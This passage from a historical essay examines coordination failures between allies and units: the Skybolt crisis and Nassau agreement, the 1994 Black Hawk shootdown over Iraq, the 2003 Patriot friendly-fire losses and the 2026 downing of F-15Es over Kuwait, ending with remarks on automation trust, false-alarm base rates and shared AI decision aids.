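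Kennedy and Macmillan settled the matter by agreeing that the United States would sell Britain Polaris missiles, and that Britain would supply the warheads and submarines and assign the force to NATO. Under the *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, Britain would use the force to defend the alliance except where the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. Macmillan had insisted on these words. The two leaders also agreed to work towards a multilateral NATO nuclear force.

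### Neustadt's explanation

In March 1963 Kennedy asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had advised him, to find out how two friendly governments had got into this position. Neustadt's report traced the crisis to a misunderstanding between them, an argument he developed in *Alliance Politics* (1970). The report itself stayed secret for some thirty years, until it was published as *Report to JFK* (1999).

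Neustadt argued that officials in each capital treated the other government as a single person, when it was a group of people with separate jobs and rivals. McNamara had to get the cancellation past the Air Force, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Congress, so he had reason to say little until he had settled his budget. Thorneycroft's government had staked its defence policy on Skybolt and would look foolish if it gave up the missile first. Each man understood his own pressures but not the other's. McNamara expected a sensible minister with a month's notice to make a request, while Thorneycroft expected an ally who was breaking a bargain to make an offer.

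The closeness of the two governments made this worse. British and American officials thought they already knew what the other side would do, and a blunt question could look like distrust. With a less familiar partner, they might have asked direct questions and checked the answers. Neustadt describes a pattern in which allies misread each other, keep quiet, are surprised, and then suspect bad faith.

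His other example was the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July, Eisenhower wrote to the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, that American opinion would not support the use of force. Macmillan, then chancellor of the exchequer, saw Eisenhower in September. They hardly discussed Suez, but Macmillan left convinced that the president would go along with whatever Britain did. Eden and his colleagues expected Eisenhower to grumble and then stand by his wartime friends. They gave too little weight to the fact that he was campaigning as a man of peace for re-election on 6 November. Eisenhower found it hard to believe that Eden would go to war against his advice. British and French troops began landing on 5 November, and the United States refused to support the falling pound. Britain accepted a ceasefire the next day.

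Eden probably would not have invaded if he had judged Eisenhower correctly, so Suez passes the working test for a coordination failure. But Britain also deliberately hid its plans from Washington. It had secretly arranged with France and Israel that Israel would attack first, giving Britain and France an excuse to intervene. Eden's government avoided asking for American consent partly because it feared the answer, which is a different problem from being too close to ask. The British and American governments also disagreed about whether to use force at all. At Nassau, Macmillan cited the Soviet missile threats during Suez as a reason for Britain to keep its own deterrent.

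### How far interests clashed

Many people in Britain suspected that Kennedy had cancelled Skybolt to force the country to stop being a nuclear power. The Spectator's *Danger* (1962), written as the Nassau talks opened, considered this possibility and concluded that if the motive was only to save money, the handling had been inexcusably tactless.

The suspicion was partly right. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, Rusk reminded McNamara of a 1961 directive that it would be desirable for the British to "phase out of the nuclear deterrent business". The United States was not to prolong the life of the British force, except by continuing Skybolt if American needs alone justified it. Rusk asked both departments not to hint to Thorneycroft that the special relationship might expand or shrink. If Thorneycroft asked about missiles like Polaris, they should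 tell him that the United States would help only with a force under multilateral control. *Prelude to the Skybolt Crisis* (Jones, 2019) recounts that McNamara had also attacked small national nuclear forces in a public speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962. At Nassau, Kennedy told Macmillan that American policy had constantly aimed at "discrediting national nuclear deterrents", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 20 December.

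Rusk had asked officials to stay silent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that closeness alone kept them quiet. The British did not always see Washington as united, either. In a record dated 19 September 1962, the Ministry of Defence (1962) noted that Kennedy and McNamara's caution about a European nuclear force differed from the views of other American officials.

But there is little sign that the Americans cancelled Skybolt to disarm Britain. Its cost and poor reliability were reason enough, since they had better missiles. They also offered Britain several ways to keep its bombers useful. Rusk, who wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons in the long run, was the one who argued on 10 December for a major effort to help it finish Skybolt. *The Skybolt Missile Cancellation* (1995), a Virginia Tech thesis, attributes the decision mainly to changes in American military policy and to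 disarmament efforts, and attributes the crisis partly to how the administration made decisions.

Some historians suspect London instead, and ask whether ministers understood the warnings but preferred to appear surprised, because a broken promise would give them a stronger claim to Polaris. Jo Grimond, the Liberal leader, reminded Thorneycroft in the Commons that a congressional committee had been criticising Skybolt for two and a half years. The crisis also brought Britain better terms than Rusk had been prepared to give. But planning it would have put the government's own survival at great risk, and Macmillan's explanation that he discounted the rumours is quite believable.

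The misunderstanding explains the timing of the crisis and much of the anger, but the dispute over Polaris came from a real difference of interest. If Thorneycroft had known McNamara's intentions in September, the two governments could have argued in private and perhaps kept Skybolt as a stopgap. They would still have disagreed about whether Britain should have its own nuclear weapons, so Britain's fear of abandonment was partly justified.

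### What the Polaris settlement fixed and cost

Polaris gave Britain a proven missile on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find. The two governments signed the sales agreement on 6 April 1963, and the first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968. The Royal Navy took over the main nuclear role from the air force. Hansard (1963) records a minister assuring the Commons in January 1963 that the submarines could fire "on British orders at any time". But Britain still depended on an American supplier. Other users of American technology discovered the same dependence in June 2026, when allies lost access to two of Anthropic's models.

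The settlement also weakened Britain's position in Europe. Macmillan had told Kennedy that the feared effect of a new agreement on Britain's application to join the European Economic Community would be "frankly absolutely none". On 14 January 1963 de Gaulle vetoed the application and gave British dependence on the United States as one of his main reasons. He had other objections to British membership and may well have vetoed it anyway, but Nassau gave him a convenient argument.

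The wording agreed at Nassau led to a new misunderstanding. The Americans wanted a NATO force with crews from several countries on each ship, while Macmillan had in mind national forces that each government could withdraw. According to a record held by the National Security Archive, Denis Healey, who became defence secretary when Labour came to power in 1964, asked American officials how the two ideas could have become so confused. George Ball, who had been at Nassau, explained that the two sides had clarified their terminology only afterwards.

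The mixed force never came into being, but Britain's supply of Polaris missiles did not depend on it. In a letter read into Hansard in April 1963, Rusk confirmed that the United States would supply them even if the plan for a multilateral force proved "incapable of fulfillment". The letter gave Britain a written answer to the question that the 1960 papers had left open.

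## The Black Hawk shootdown over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot both down, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had about eight minutes to discover their mistake, whereas ministers in the Skybolt crisis had a month in which a plain question could have corrected theirs. According to Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, the dead were fifteen Americans, five Kurds, three Turkish officers, two British officers and a French officer. The weather was clear. One radar aircraft was responsible for controlling both the fighters and the helicopters, and its crew knew that the helicopters were flying.

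An Air Force accident board under Major General James Andrus investigated the shootdown for six weeks. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the board's work in a 1997 report, *Operation Provide Comfort*, and corrected it on several points. An Air Force official who knew the evidence said the shootdown involved more than 130 separate mistakes.

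### The no-fly zone and the AWACS

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Iraqi army crushed a Kurdish revolt, and more than half a million Kurds fled their homes. The United States and twelve other countries launched Operation Provide Comfort to aid and protect them. They banned Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel, and American, British, French and Turkish aircraft patrolled this no-fly zone. A small coalition team at Zakhu, a town near the Turkish border, handled relations with the Kurds and the Iraqi military. A US Army detachment flew the team in Black Hawk helicopters.

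Controllers aboard an AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System), a large aircraft with a long-range radar, directed air traffic in the zone while circling over Turkey. The en-route controller handled coalition aircraft flying to and from Iraq, and the zone controller handled those inside the zone. The AWACS also carried a surveillance team and an officer called the Airborne Command Element, who acted for the ground-based director of air operations and could call off an attack.

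On the morning of 14 April, the two Black Hawks were taking the new head of the Zakhu team to meet United Nations and Kurdish representatives in Irbil and another town, deeper inside Iraq than the helicopters usually went. Their pilots told the AWACS crew that they were leaving Zakhu. Twenty-six minutes later, two F-15 fighters crossed into Iraq to check the zone for hostile aircraft before the day's other flights.

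Within two minutes the lead pilot's radar detected a low, slow-moving contact. He reported its position, and a controller answered that he had nothing there. The pilot queried the contact electronically but got no lasting friendly reply. When he reported it again, a controller confirmed a radar return there but did not mention that it might be friendly. Each pilot then flew past the helicopters once. The lead pilot misidentified them as Hinds, Russian-built attack helicopters that Iraq used, and told the AWACS that he was engaging. He destroyed the rear Black Hawk with one missile, and his wingman destroyed the other.

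### Orders, codes and radios

The coalition's flying rules should have kept the two pairs apart by barring all other aircraft from the zone until fighters had swept it. But the task force had exempted the helicopters' trips to Zakhu without telling the fighter pilots or the AWACS crews. The daily flying order gave times for other aircraft but listed the helicopters' times only as "as required", because their plans changed at short notice. The F-15 pilots carried a summary of the order, and whoever prepared it had left out the helicopter line because it contained nothing useful.

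The operation's plan made the commander of the ground forces responsible for coordinating helicopter flights. That post disappeared when most of the ground troops left in September 1991, and nobody rewrote the plan. According to Eflein, the colonel who inherited the duty was unaware of it.

The general in charge of the task force thought the system was working. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, he flew F-16s and saw the helicopters' schedules at the F-16 briefings, so he assumed that every squadron received them. But the head of that F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the schedules, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter. The F-15s did not fly such missions, and their squadron leader had not asked for them.

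A fighter can also check an unknown aircraft electronically with identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. The fighter transmits a coded query, and a transponder on the other aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. But a friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its transponder is broken, switched off, wrongly set or blocked by a mountain, so silence is poor evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

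The system had several modes. Mode I had 32 codes, each shared by a group of aircraft. Mode II had 4,096, enough to give each aircraft its own. Mode IV used encryption and worked only if both aircraft carried matching keys, so a reply in that mode was the most trustworthy. Aircraft were supposed to change their Mode I code on entering Iraq, but the Black Hawks kept the code for Turkey. Other helicopter pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had ever corrected them.

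Andrus concluded that the fighters got no Mode I reply because of the wrong code, but GAO found that he was mistaken. An Air Force task force had determined that, with the settings the pilots described, their displays should have shown any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever its code. The AWACS was receiving friendly replies from the helicopters in both modes at the time. In Mode IV, the lead pilot saw a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing, and later attempts also failed. Nobody has established why, but Andrus's opinion, which GAO reprinted, lists five possible causes, including the mountains and interference between the two helicopters' replies.

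The fighter pilots could not simply have called the helicopters by radio, because the Black Hawks had stayed on the en-route frequency while the fighters had switched to the one for the zone. The task force's commander knew this and regarded it as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. Even on a shared frequency, the fighters would have had to turn off their anti-jamming mode to talk to the helicopters, and the rules for when to do so did not mention Black Hawks. Helicopter pilots later testified that in October 1993 they had asked for a way to talk to the fighters, after fighters had repeatedly locked their radars onto them.

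### The AWACS crew and the visual check

The en-route controller knew that the helicopters had left Zakhu but thought they were still near the border. Their pilots had given their destination by the code word for Irbil, which he did not recognise or look up. As was normal for helicopters, he did not hand them over to the zone controller, who was talking to the F-15s. When mountains hid the Black Hawks from the radar, the symbol marking them as helicopters vanished from the screens. A surveillance officer placed an arrow on the senior director's display to ask about it, but the director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after a minute.

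The crew also disagreed about who had to identify unknown aircraft. The surveillance staff later said they covered the area south of the 36th parallel and the controllers covered the zone itself. The controllers thought surveillance identified unknown aircraft everywhere, and Air Force regulations supported them. Both groups were facing possible charges when they gave these accounts, so they may have overstated the confusion. But Andrus also found that the crew shared a belief that the helicopters were not really part of the operation.

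This was the crew's first mission together. They had done one of the two simulator sessions they were due before deployment, and it had not included Black Hawks. The Air Force had put experienced staff on board to guide them, but one was taking a break in the galley and another was reading and napping in the rest area.

The pilots then had to identify the helicopters by sight. The lead pilot passed them at about 450 knots and looked at them for three or four seconds. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which resembled the weapon mounts of a Hind. Army photographs used in the pilots' training showed Black Hawks from the ground and without these tanks. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds, and the wingman replied "tally two". The wingman later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took the call as confirmation,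 while the wingman had accepted the lead pilot's identification. The second look therefore added almost nothing, an extreme example of a double check making each checker less careful.

The flying rules also required pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to the officer serving as Airborne Command Element. The F-15 pilots did not do this. The officer heard the interception over the radio, but he was worried about an Iraqi trap and expected the pilots to say what they intended or ask for guidance before they fired. The accident board thought the pilots had reason to believe he was listening. It also repeated a former commander's statement that the officer had no authority to intervene, but GAO found that statement to be wrong.

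### Practical drift

Most of these habits had caused no trouble for years. Snook, a US Army officer, used practical drift to explain them in *Friendly Fire* (2000). His publisher, Princeton University Press, describes him as a victim of friendly fire himself.

The helicopters' separate procedures show how such drift begins. On a typical trip they flew from Turkey to Zakhu and back, staying close to the border. The rules required their pilots to change code, frequency and controller on the way in, and change all three back soon afterwards. Instead they kept their Turkish settings, and the AWACS crews left them with the en-route controller, who was already on their frequency. This saved both groups effort. Before the shootdown, the operation's aircraft had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident.

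In Snook's account, drift becomes dangerous when groups with their own habits suddenly have to rely on each other. Each group knows its own shortcuts but assumes that everyone else still follows the rules. The F-15 pilots searched the zone as though any friendly aircraft would arrive after them, with the right code and on the right frequency. The helicopter crews flew to Irbil much as they would have flown to Zakhu, and relied on the AWACS to tell the fighters about them by radio, which was the normal procedure because the helicopters' plans reached the Air Force too late for the morning briefings. If the pilots had known how the Army really flew, they would have had good reason to suspect that two slow helicopters without the right code were their own, so the shootdown passes the working test for a coordination failure.

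### Control and feedback

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organisation sets limits on the level below it, such as a rule against firing until a pilot knows who is in the area. Each level needs feedback about what is happening to enforce those limits. A thermostat whose thermometer reads too low will overheat a room even if everything else works as designed, and a commander with misleading information can make a similar mistake.

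The task force commander was getting such information. He often flew as a passenger in the Black Hawks, and the AWACS seemed to be following them properly. The F-16 briefings also reassured him. But he had no formal procedure for checking whether the F-15 pilots received the schedules or whether the AWACS crews tracked helicopters for their whole flight. The Army and Air Force chains of command met only at his level, so nobody below him was well placed to compare the two.

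Leveson and colleagues disagree with Snook about why the en-route controller did not hand over the helicopters. Snook blames a broken computer terminal, which had separated the en-route controller from the zone controller. Leveson and colleagues reply that en-route controllers normally kept the helicopters even when the two controllers sat side by side. The command had never written a procedure for handing helicopters over, so the crews could not have drifted from one. The outdated plan and incompatible radios are also hard to describe as drifting habits. The plan stayed the same while the organisation changed, and the two services had bought their radios without making sure they were compatible.

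Leveson's analysis better explains why the problems lasted for three years, because it identifies who should have noticed them and what information that person lacked. Snook's is better at explaining why sensible people saw nothing wrong. Both were written with hindsight. After almost any accident, an investigator can find a rule that should have existed or a check that someone should have made. With 130 mistakes in this case, it is hard to tell which mattered.

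### The case against the pilots

A simpler explanation is that two pilots failed to look properly before they fired. The helicopters were flying away from the Kurdish security zone at about 130 knots and threatened nobody. The mission director said the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the no-fly zone. The wingman later told GAO, "We should have taken another pass". The same squadron had previously met a Russian aircraft that was missing from its flight summary, and a proper visual check prevented an attack.

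The pilots may also have been in a hurry. Two F-16s were due in the zone ten to fifteen minutes after them, and F-16s had scored the operation's only fighter kill. The task force commander believed rivalry with the F-16 pilots had made the F-15 pilots rush. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored repeated orders from an Airborne Command Element to break off an interception. The director of air operations had then reminded the F-15 detachment's representative that such orders were final. The accident board did not know about this reminder.

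But the officials who stressed the pilots' indiscipline were also answering for their own part in the accident. The task force commander received a letter of admonition and lost his command. The pilots had a motive to present their actions as reasonable, because they faced possible charges of negligent homicide. Andrus wrote that the lead pilot had acted within the rules of engagement, which allowed pilots to destroy any Iraqi military aircraft in the zone. Eflein doubts this, since the rules required a positive identification and the passes were too fast and distant to provide one. She also argues that the rules were too permissive, because they treated slow helicopters like fast jets even though no Iraqi helicopter had entered the zone since the ban began.

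The officer who considered charges against the AWACS crew called the misidentification an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act", but earlier incidents make "unforeseeable" hard to accept. The helicopters' warning equipment had repeatedly shown that friendly aircraft were tracking them, once with the task force's operations officer on board. After the encounter with the Russian aircraft, the F-15 pilots had complained loudly that they needed to know about such flights before they shot someone down.

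A careful second pass would probably have corrected the misidentification and saved everyone. One sentence from the AWACS would probably have saved them too, and the pilots asked about the contact twice. The pilots' belief that no friendly helicopters were in the zone also affected what they saw. Had they known that Black Hawks were nearby, they would have been more likely to question their identification. They deserve a good deal of blame, but replacing them would have left the next crew with the same false belief about the zone.

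The Air Force investigated fourteen officers but court-martialled only the AWACS senior director, who was acquitted. It dropped charges against the wingman. In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force's chief of staff disqualified both pilots from flying for three years and barred three members of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least as long.

### What changed afterwards

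From the next day, commanders put the helicopters' flight times in the daily order and tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters. They also fitted the Black Hawks with radios that could reach the fighters and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. Every aircraft had to confirm by voice that its Mode IV was working before it entered the zone. An experienced F-15 pilot joined the task force's staff; its commander had asked for one before the accident without success. The Air Force recertified all its AWACS crews by October 1994. Between January and July 1995 it cut their time away from home on temporary duty from 166 to 135 days a year, and by August 1996 it had increased the number of crews from 28 to 40.

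There is little evidence about how well these changes worked. One officer told GAO that the new F-15 staff member "paid big dividends", but GAO did not evaluate the corrective measures. A review team made more than 40 recommendations in mid-1994, and another made 166 more in October 1995. Either the first fixes had missed a great deal or the second team searched more thoroughly. A few years without another shootdown would be weak evidence of improvement, because even if the risk had stayed at an average of one such accident every three years, the operation would have had a 37% chance of having none in the next three.

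Friendly fire continued elsewhere. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) attribute to it 6 of 33 British deaths and 19 of 139 American deaths in the main phase of the 2003 Iraq war. Those figures include ground combat as well as attacks on aircraft, so they cannot show whether the 1994 reforms failed. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was coordinating air defence for an American aircraft carrier, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) compared the incident with the 1994 shootdown that Snook studied.

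## Allied aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries in 2003 and over Kuwait in 2026

The pilots who shot down the Black Hawks in 1994 identified them by eye. In the 2003 Iraq war, US Army missile crews relied on a computer to identify targets, and they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, and press reports blame a fighter pilot. In both wars, the defenders had good reason to fear an enemy attack.

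### How a Patriot battery classifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several missile launchers. Its computer sorts the objects on the radar largely by how they move. A ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast, while an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals to destroy it, flies straight at the battery. The computer also uses IFF, a coded query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system treated the lack of an answer as one sign of a hostile missile. An aircraft with a broken transponder therefore looked more like a missile.

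In automatic mode, the computer launches missiles at any target that meets its criteria unless the crew stop it. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must give the order to fire, and they can also query a track again or ask their headquarters about it. But in both modes the computer chooses the symbols they see, so even a crew that fires by hand depends heavily on its classification.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot operations in Iraq as "largely automatic". Its task force noted that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The two jets became targets only because the system classified them as missiles.

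### The Tornado and the F/A-18

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq, was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles, and their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. With about a minute to decide, they sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply, and fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly, and their aircraft was the only one the RAF lost in the war.

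The RAF's Board of Inquiry found eight contributory factors. The first was Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, which the programmers had based on the many such missiles available around the world. The criteria were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent could meet them. The Board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

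The Tornado's IFF was also faulty. Ground crew had tested its encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported no problem. Yet there is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during the mission. The Board thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that some power failures might not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew who thought theirs was working would not have known to use it.

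All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Board counted this as another contributory factor, but the missing codes may have made no difference, because a transponder without power would probably not have replied in Mode 1 either.

A better view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew more. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought that with a better view, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

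The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for aircraft returning to the base. Whoever wrote them had not allowed for where the Patriots were or where their missiles could reach. As in 1994, the Army and the air commanders had separate chains of command. The land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the American batteries, while an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace. Liaison officers worked at both headquarters, but the Board found "a breakdown in planning and communication".

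The loss of the Tornado meets the working test for a coordination failure. The Patriot crew did not know that a British aircraft was due on that route, and the Tornado crew did not know that their aircraft had stopped identifying itself. If either crew had known, the Tornado would probably have survived.

The two governments emphasised different causes. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, said the Patriot system had misidentified the Tornado because the aircraft's transponder failed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigators found the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British Board agreed, but thought the rules were too weak to protect friendly aircraft. Five of its eight factors concerned the Patriot and the way the Army used it.

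On 2 April, ten days after the loss of the Tornado, two Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) reported that he died instantly. Much less is publicly known about the causes of this shootdown. According to the Defense Science Board's public summary, the system classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so the F/A-18 must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. The full report is classified, and the summary says there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

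In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they had mistaken for an enemy missile site.

### Why the crews trusted the system

In early 2004 the Army Research Laboratory began to study the Patriot crews at the request of Major General Michael Vane, the chief of air defence artillery. Vane was worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and their "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The British Board found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, so their trust came from training rather than carelessness. The Register's account of the British findings mentions "inexperienced US troops", but the Board's own summary describes the crew as fully trained. Their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat, with little attention to false alarms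 or to the weapons Iraq had.

That training suited the war the Patriot's designers had in mind, in which many missiles might arrive at once. But in Iraq, according to the Defense Science Board, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a large share of the alarms will be false, even from a very accurate system.

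Suppose, for illustration, that the computer recognises every enemy missile but mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. In 41,000 sorties it would make about four such mistakes. The table shows how far a crew could then trust a missile symbol.

| Enemy missiles | Friendly aircraft classified as missiles | Chance that a missile symbol is a friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 31% |
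| 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 900 | 4 | 0.4% |

The computer is equally accurate in all three rows. A crew facing 900 missiles could trust its alarms almost completely, while a crew facing nine should expect nearly a third of them to be false. The actual record was not far from the first row. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two allied aircraft, so 18% of their targets were friendly. Yet they engaged only about one coalition sortie in 20,000, and few people would call the system unreliable if they heard only that figure.

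Crews who hesitated over every symbol might have let a ballistic missile through. As it was, none of the nine caused damage or loss of life, and the Defense Science Board judged the Patriots' missile defence a substantial success. The case for waiting is stronger for the Tornado. The British Board thought that because the Tornado's flight path was about to change, the computer would probably have reclassified it if the Patriot crew had waited. But waiting could have killed the crew if the symbol had been correct.

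### What the inquiries recommended

The RAF commander who reviewed the Board's findings recommended that every crew confirm with a controller after take-off that its IFF was responding. He also wanted the Tornado modified so that any IFF failure would set off the cockpit warning. These were good remedies for the fault the Board had found, because a crew would then know when its allies could not recognise its aircraft.

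The American problem was larger. The Defense Science Board task force found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war and badly in many earlier exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that the different air defence systems had no communication links or means of matching one radar's tracks with another's, and it criticised the common assumption that they regularly shared data. Commanders therefore lacked the shared picture of the sky they were relying on. The task force recommended better links, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and changes to software and training that would give crews more control.

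Some of these weaknesses recurred in the Navy. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reported that rushed training and failed equipment contributed to the USS Gettysburg's shootdown of an American fighter in December 2024.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. At 7:03 a.m. local time on 2 March, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, as CENTCOM confirmed in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected and survived. Neither the American nor the Kuwaiti government identified the unit that had fired (Jennings, *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire', crews eject*, 2026).

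Many people first suspected a Patriot battery because Kuwait has Patriots. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. Its reporter, quoted by the defence news site TWZ (2026), cited three people familiar with initial reports. The Journal's sources said that a single jet may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, according to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. CENTCOM has not confirmed this.

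Unauthenticated videos posted online support the reports. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes one showing an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. The missile was probably a heat-seeker, which gives off no radar signal, so the American crews may have had no warning. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that he could not understand how anyone could make this mistake, unless a ground controller had directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft and the pilot "has seen what he wanted to see". He found even that barely plausible, because he could imagine someone launching one missile by accident, but not three.

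TWZ also discussed the suggestion that the Kuwaiti pilot had attacked deliberately, which it considered possible but hard to believe. A deliberate attack would not be a coordination failure. The pilot may instead have mistaken the F-15Es for Iranian MiG-29s. Iranian aircraft were a real danger that week, when a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers heading for a large air base in Qatar. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both the F/A-18 and the F-15E carry IFF, which should have helped to distinguish American jets from Iranian ones. The reports do not explain why the pilot fired.

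In June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three men who claimed to have caused the confusion. They said they had flown two old F-5 fighters to Kuwait at less than 50 feet, in radio silence, and bombed Camp Buehring, an American base (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). They said the raid so confused the Kuwaitis that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15s. CENTCOM had mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft, so some kind of raid is plausible. But the men had an obvious reason to boast, and newspapers had been reporting the Kuwaiti fighter's role since March, so their account is weak evidence about why the pilot fired. Even if the raid happened as described, the Kuwaitis still had to tell their attackers from their allies.

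Neither government had published a final investigation by early December 2026. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that the misidentification was still unexplained. *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), updated in October, relies on CENTCOM's March statement for these losses. The report lists four F-15Es destroyed since the war began, so an ally shot down three of the four.

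On 4 December an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 after Iranian drone and missile threats near the Strait of Hormuz. Toropin (2026) reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the pilot survived and that the Pentagon would now call such events "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

### Blaming the machine

New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) appeared three days after the shootdown. It linked the loss to the ongoing dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over fully automated weapons, and said the general consensus was that a Kuwaiti Patriot was the likely cause. The article mentioned the Journal's report of a piloted jet and acknowledged that the cause might have been human error. But its headline pointed to AI, and later evidence suggests that AI was not the cause.

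Investigators can also make the opposite mistake, blaming the crew and overlooking problems with the software. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development and procurement contribute to military accidents, examines the Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

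CNAS (2017), the think tank that published a report on the Patriot by the Army psychologist John Hawley, attributes the 2003 shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures". The Patriot's computer applied its criteria as programmed when it classified the Tornado as a missile, but people had written those criteria, sent the battery to war before its communications equipment arrived, and taught the crew to fire early. The Kuwaiti case may also turn out to be mixed. If a ground controller sent the pilot after the wrong aircraft, investigators will need to know what was on the controller's screen.

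The 2003 shootdowns therefore do not show that removing the automation would have solved the problem. Pilots identifying aircraft by eye killed 26 people in 1994, and a pilot reportedly shot down three friendly jets at close range in 2026. These cases also do not show that people are worse than computers at identifying aircraft. Comparing the two would require knowing how often each encounters friendly aircraft and correctly holds fire, and nobody has published comparable figures.

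Automation did make a difference in 2003, though, because it gave the crew a confident classification and very little time to question it. It can also spread a mistake further than one pilot's misjudgment would, since overly broad criteria can produce the same error at every battery that uses them. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units in Iraq and the surrounding region, 22 of them from four countries other than the United States.

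### Decision aids shared by several countries

An AI decision aid sorts incoming information and recommends actions to a person, such as treating a radar track as hostile. Allies are starting to share such systems, including within NATO. The Patriot of 2003 is an imperfect guide to them because engineers wrote its classification rules by hand, so the Board could inspect the rules and see that they were too broad. A modern system that has learned from examples may have no such rules to inspect.

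The arithmetic in the table applies to both kinds of system. Even if a supplier accurately reports that an aid makes one mistake in 10,000, a third of an ally's alarms may be false if the ally uses the aid where real attacks are rare. Each country therefore needs to know how often alarms are likely to be wrong in its own operations. Crews also need practice with false alarms, which the Tornado battery's training had neglected.

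Allies should also test how their forces appear to one another's systems. The RAF had checked the Tornado's transponder, but nobody seems to have checked whether a Patriot would mistake a Tornado descending towards Ali Al Salem without IFF for a missile. Real or simulated test flights could have exposed the problem before the war. The equivalent for an AI system would be to test it against each ally's aircraft, including those with faulty equipment, before relying on it in a joint operation.

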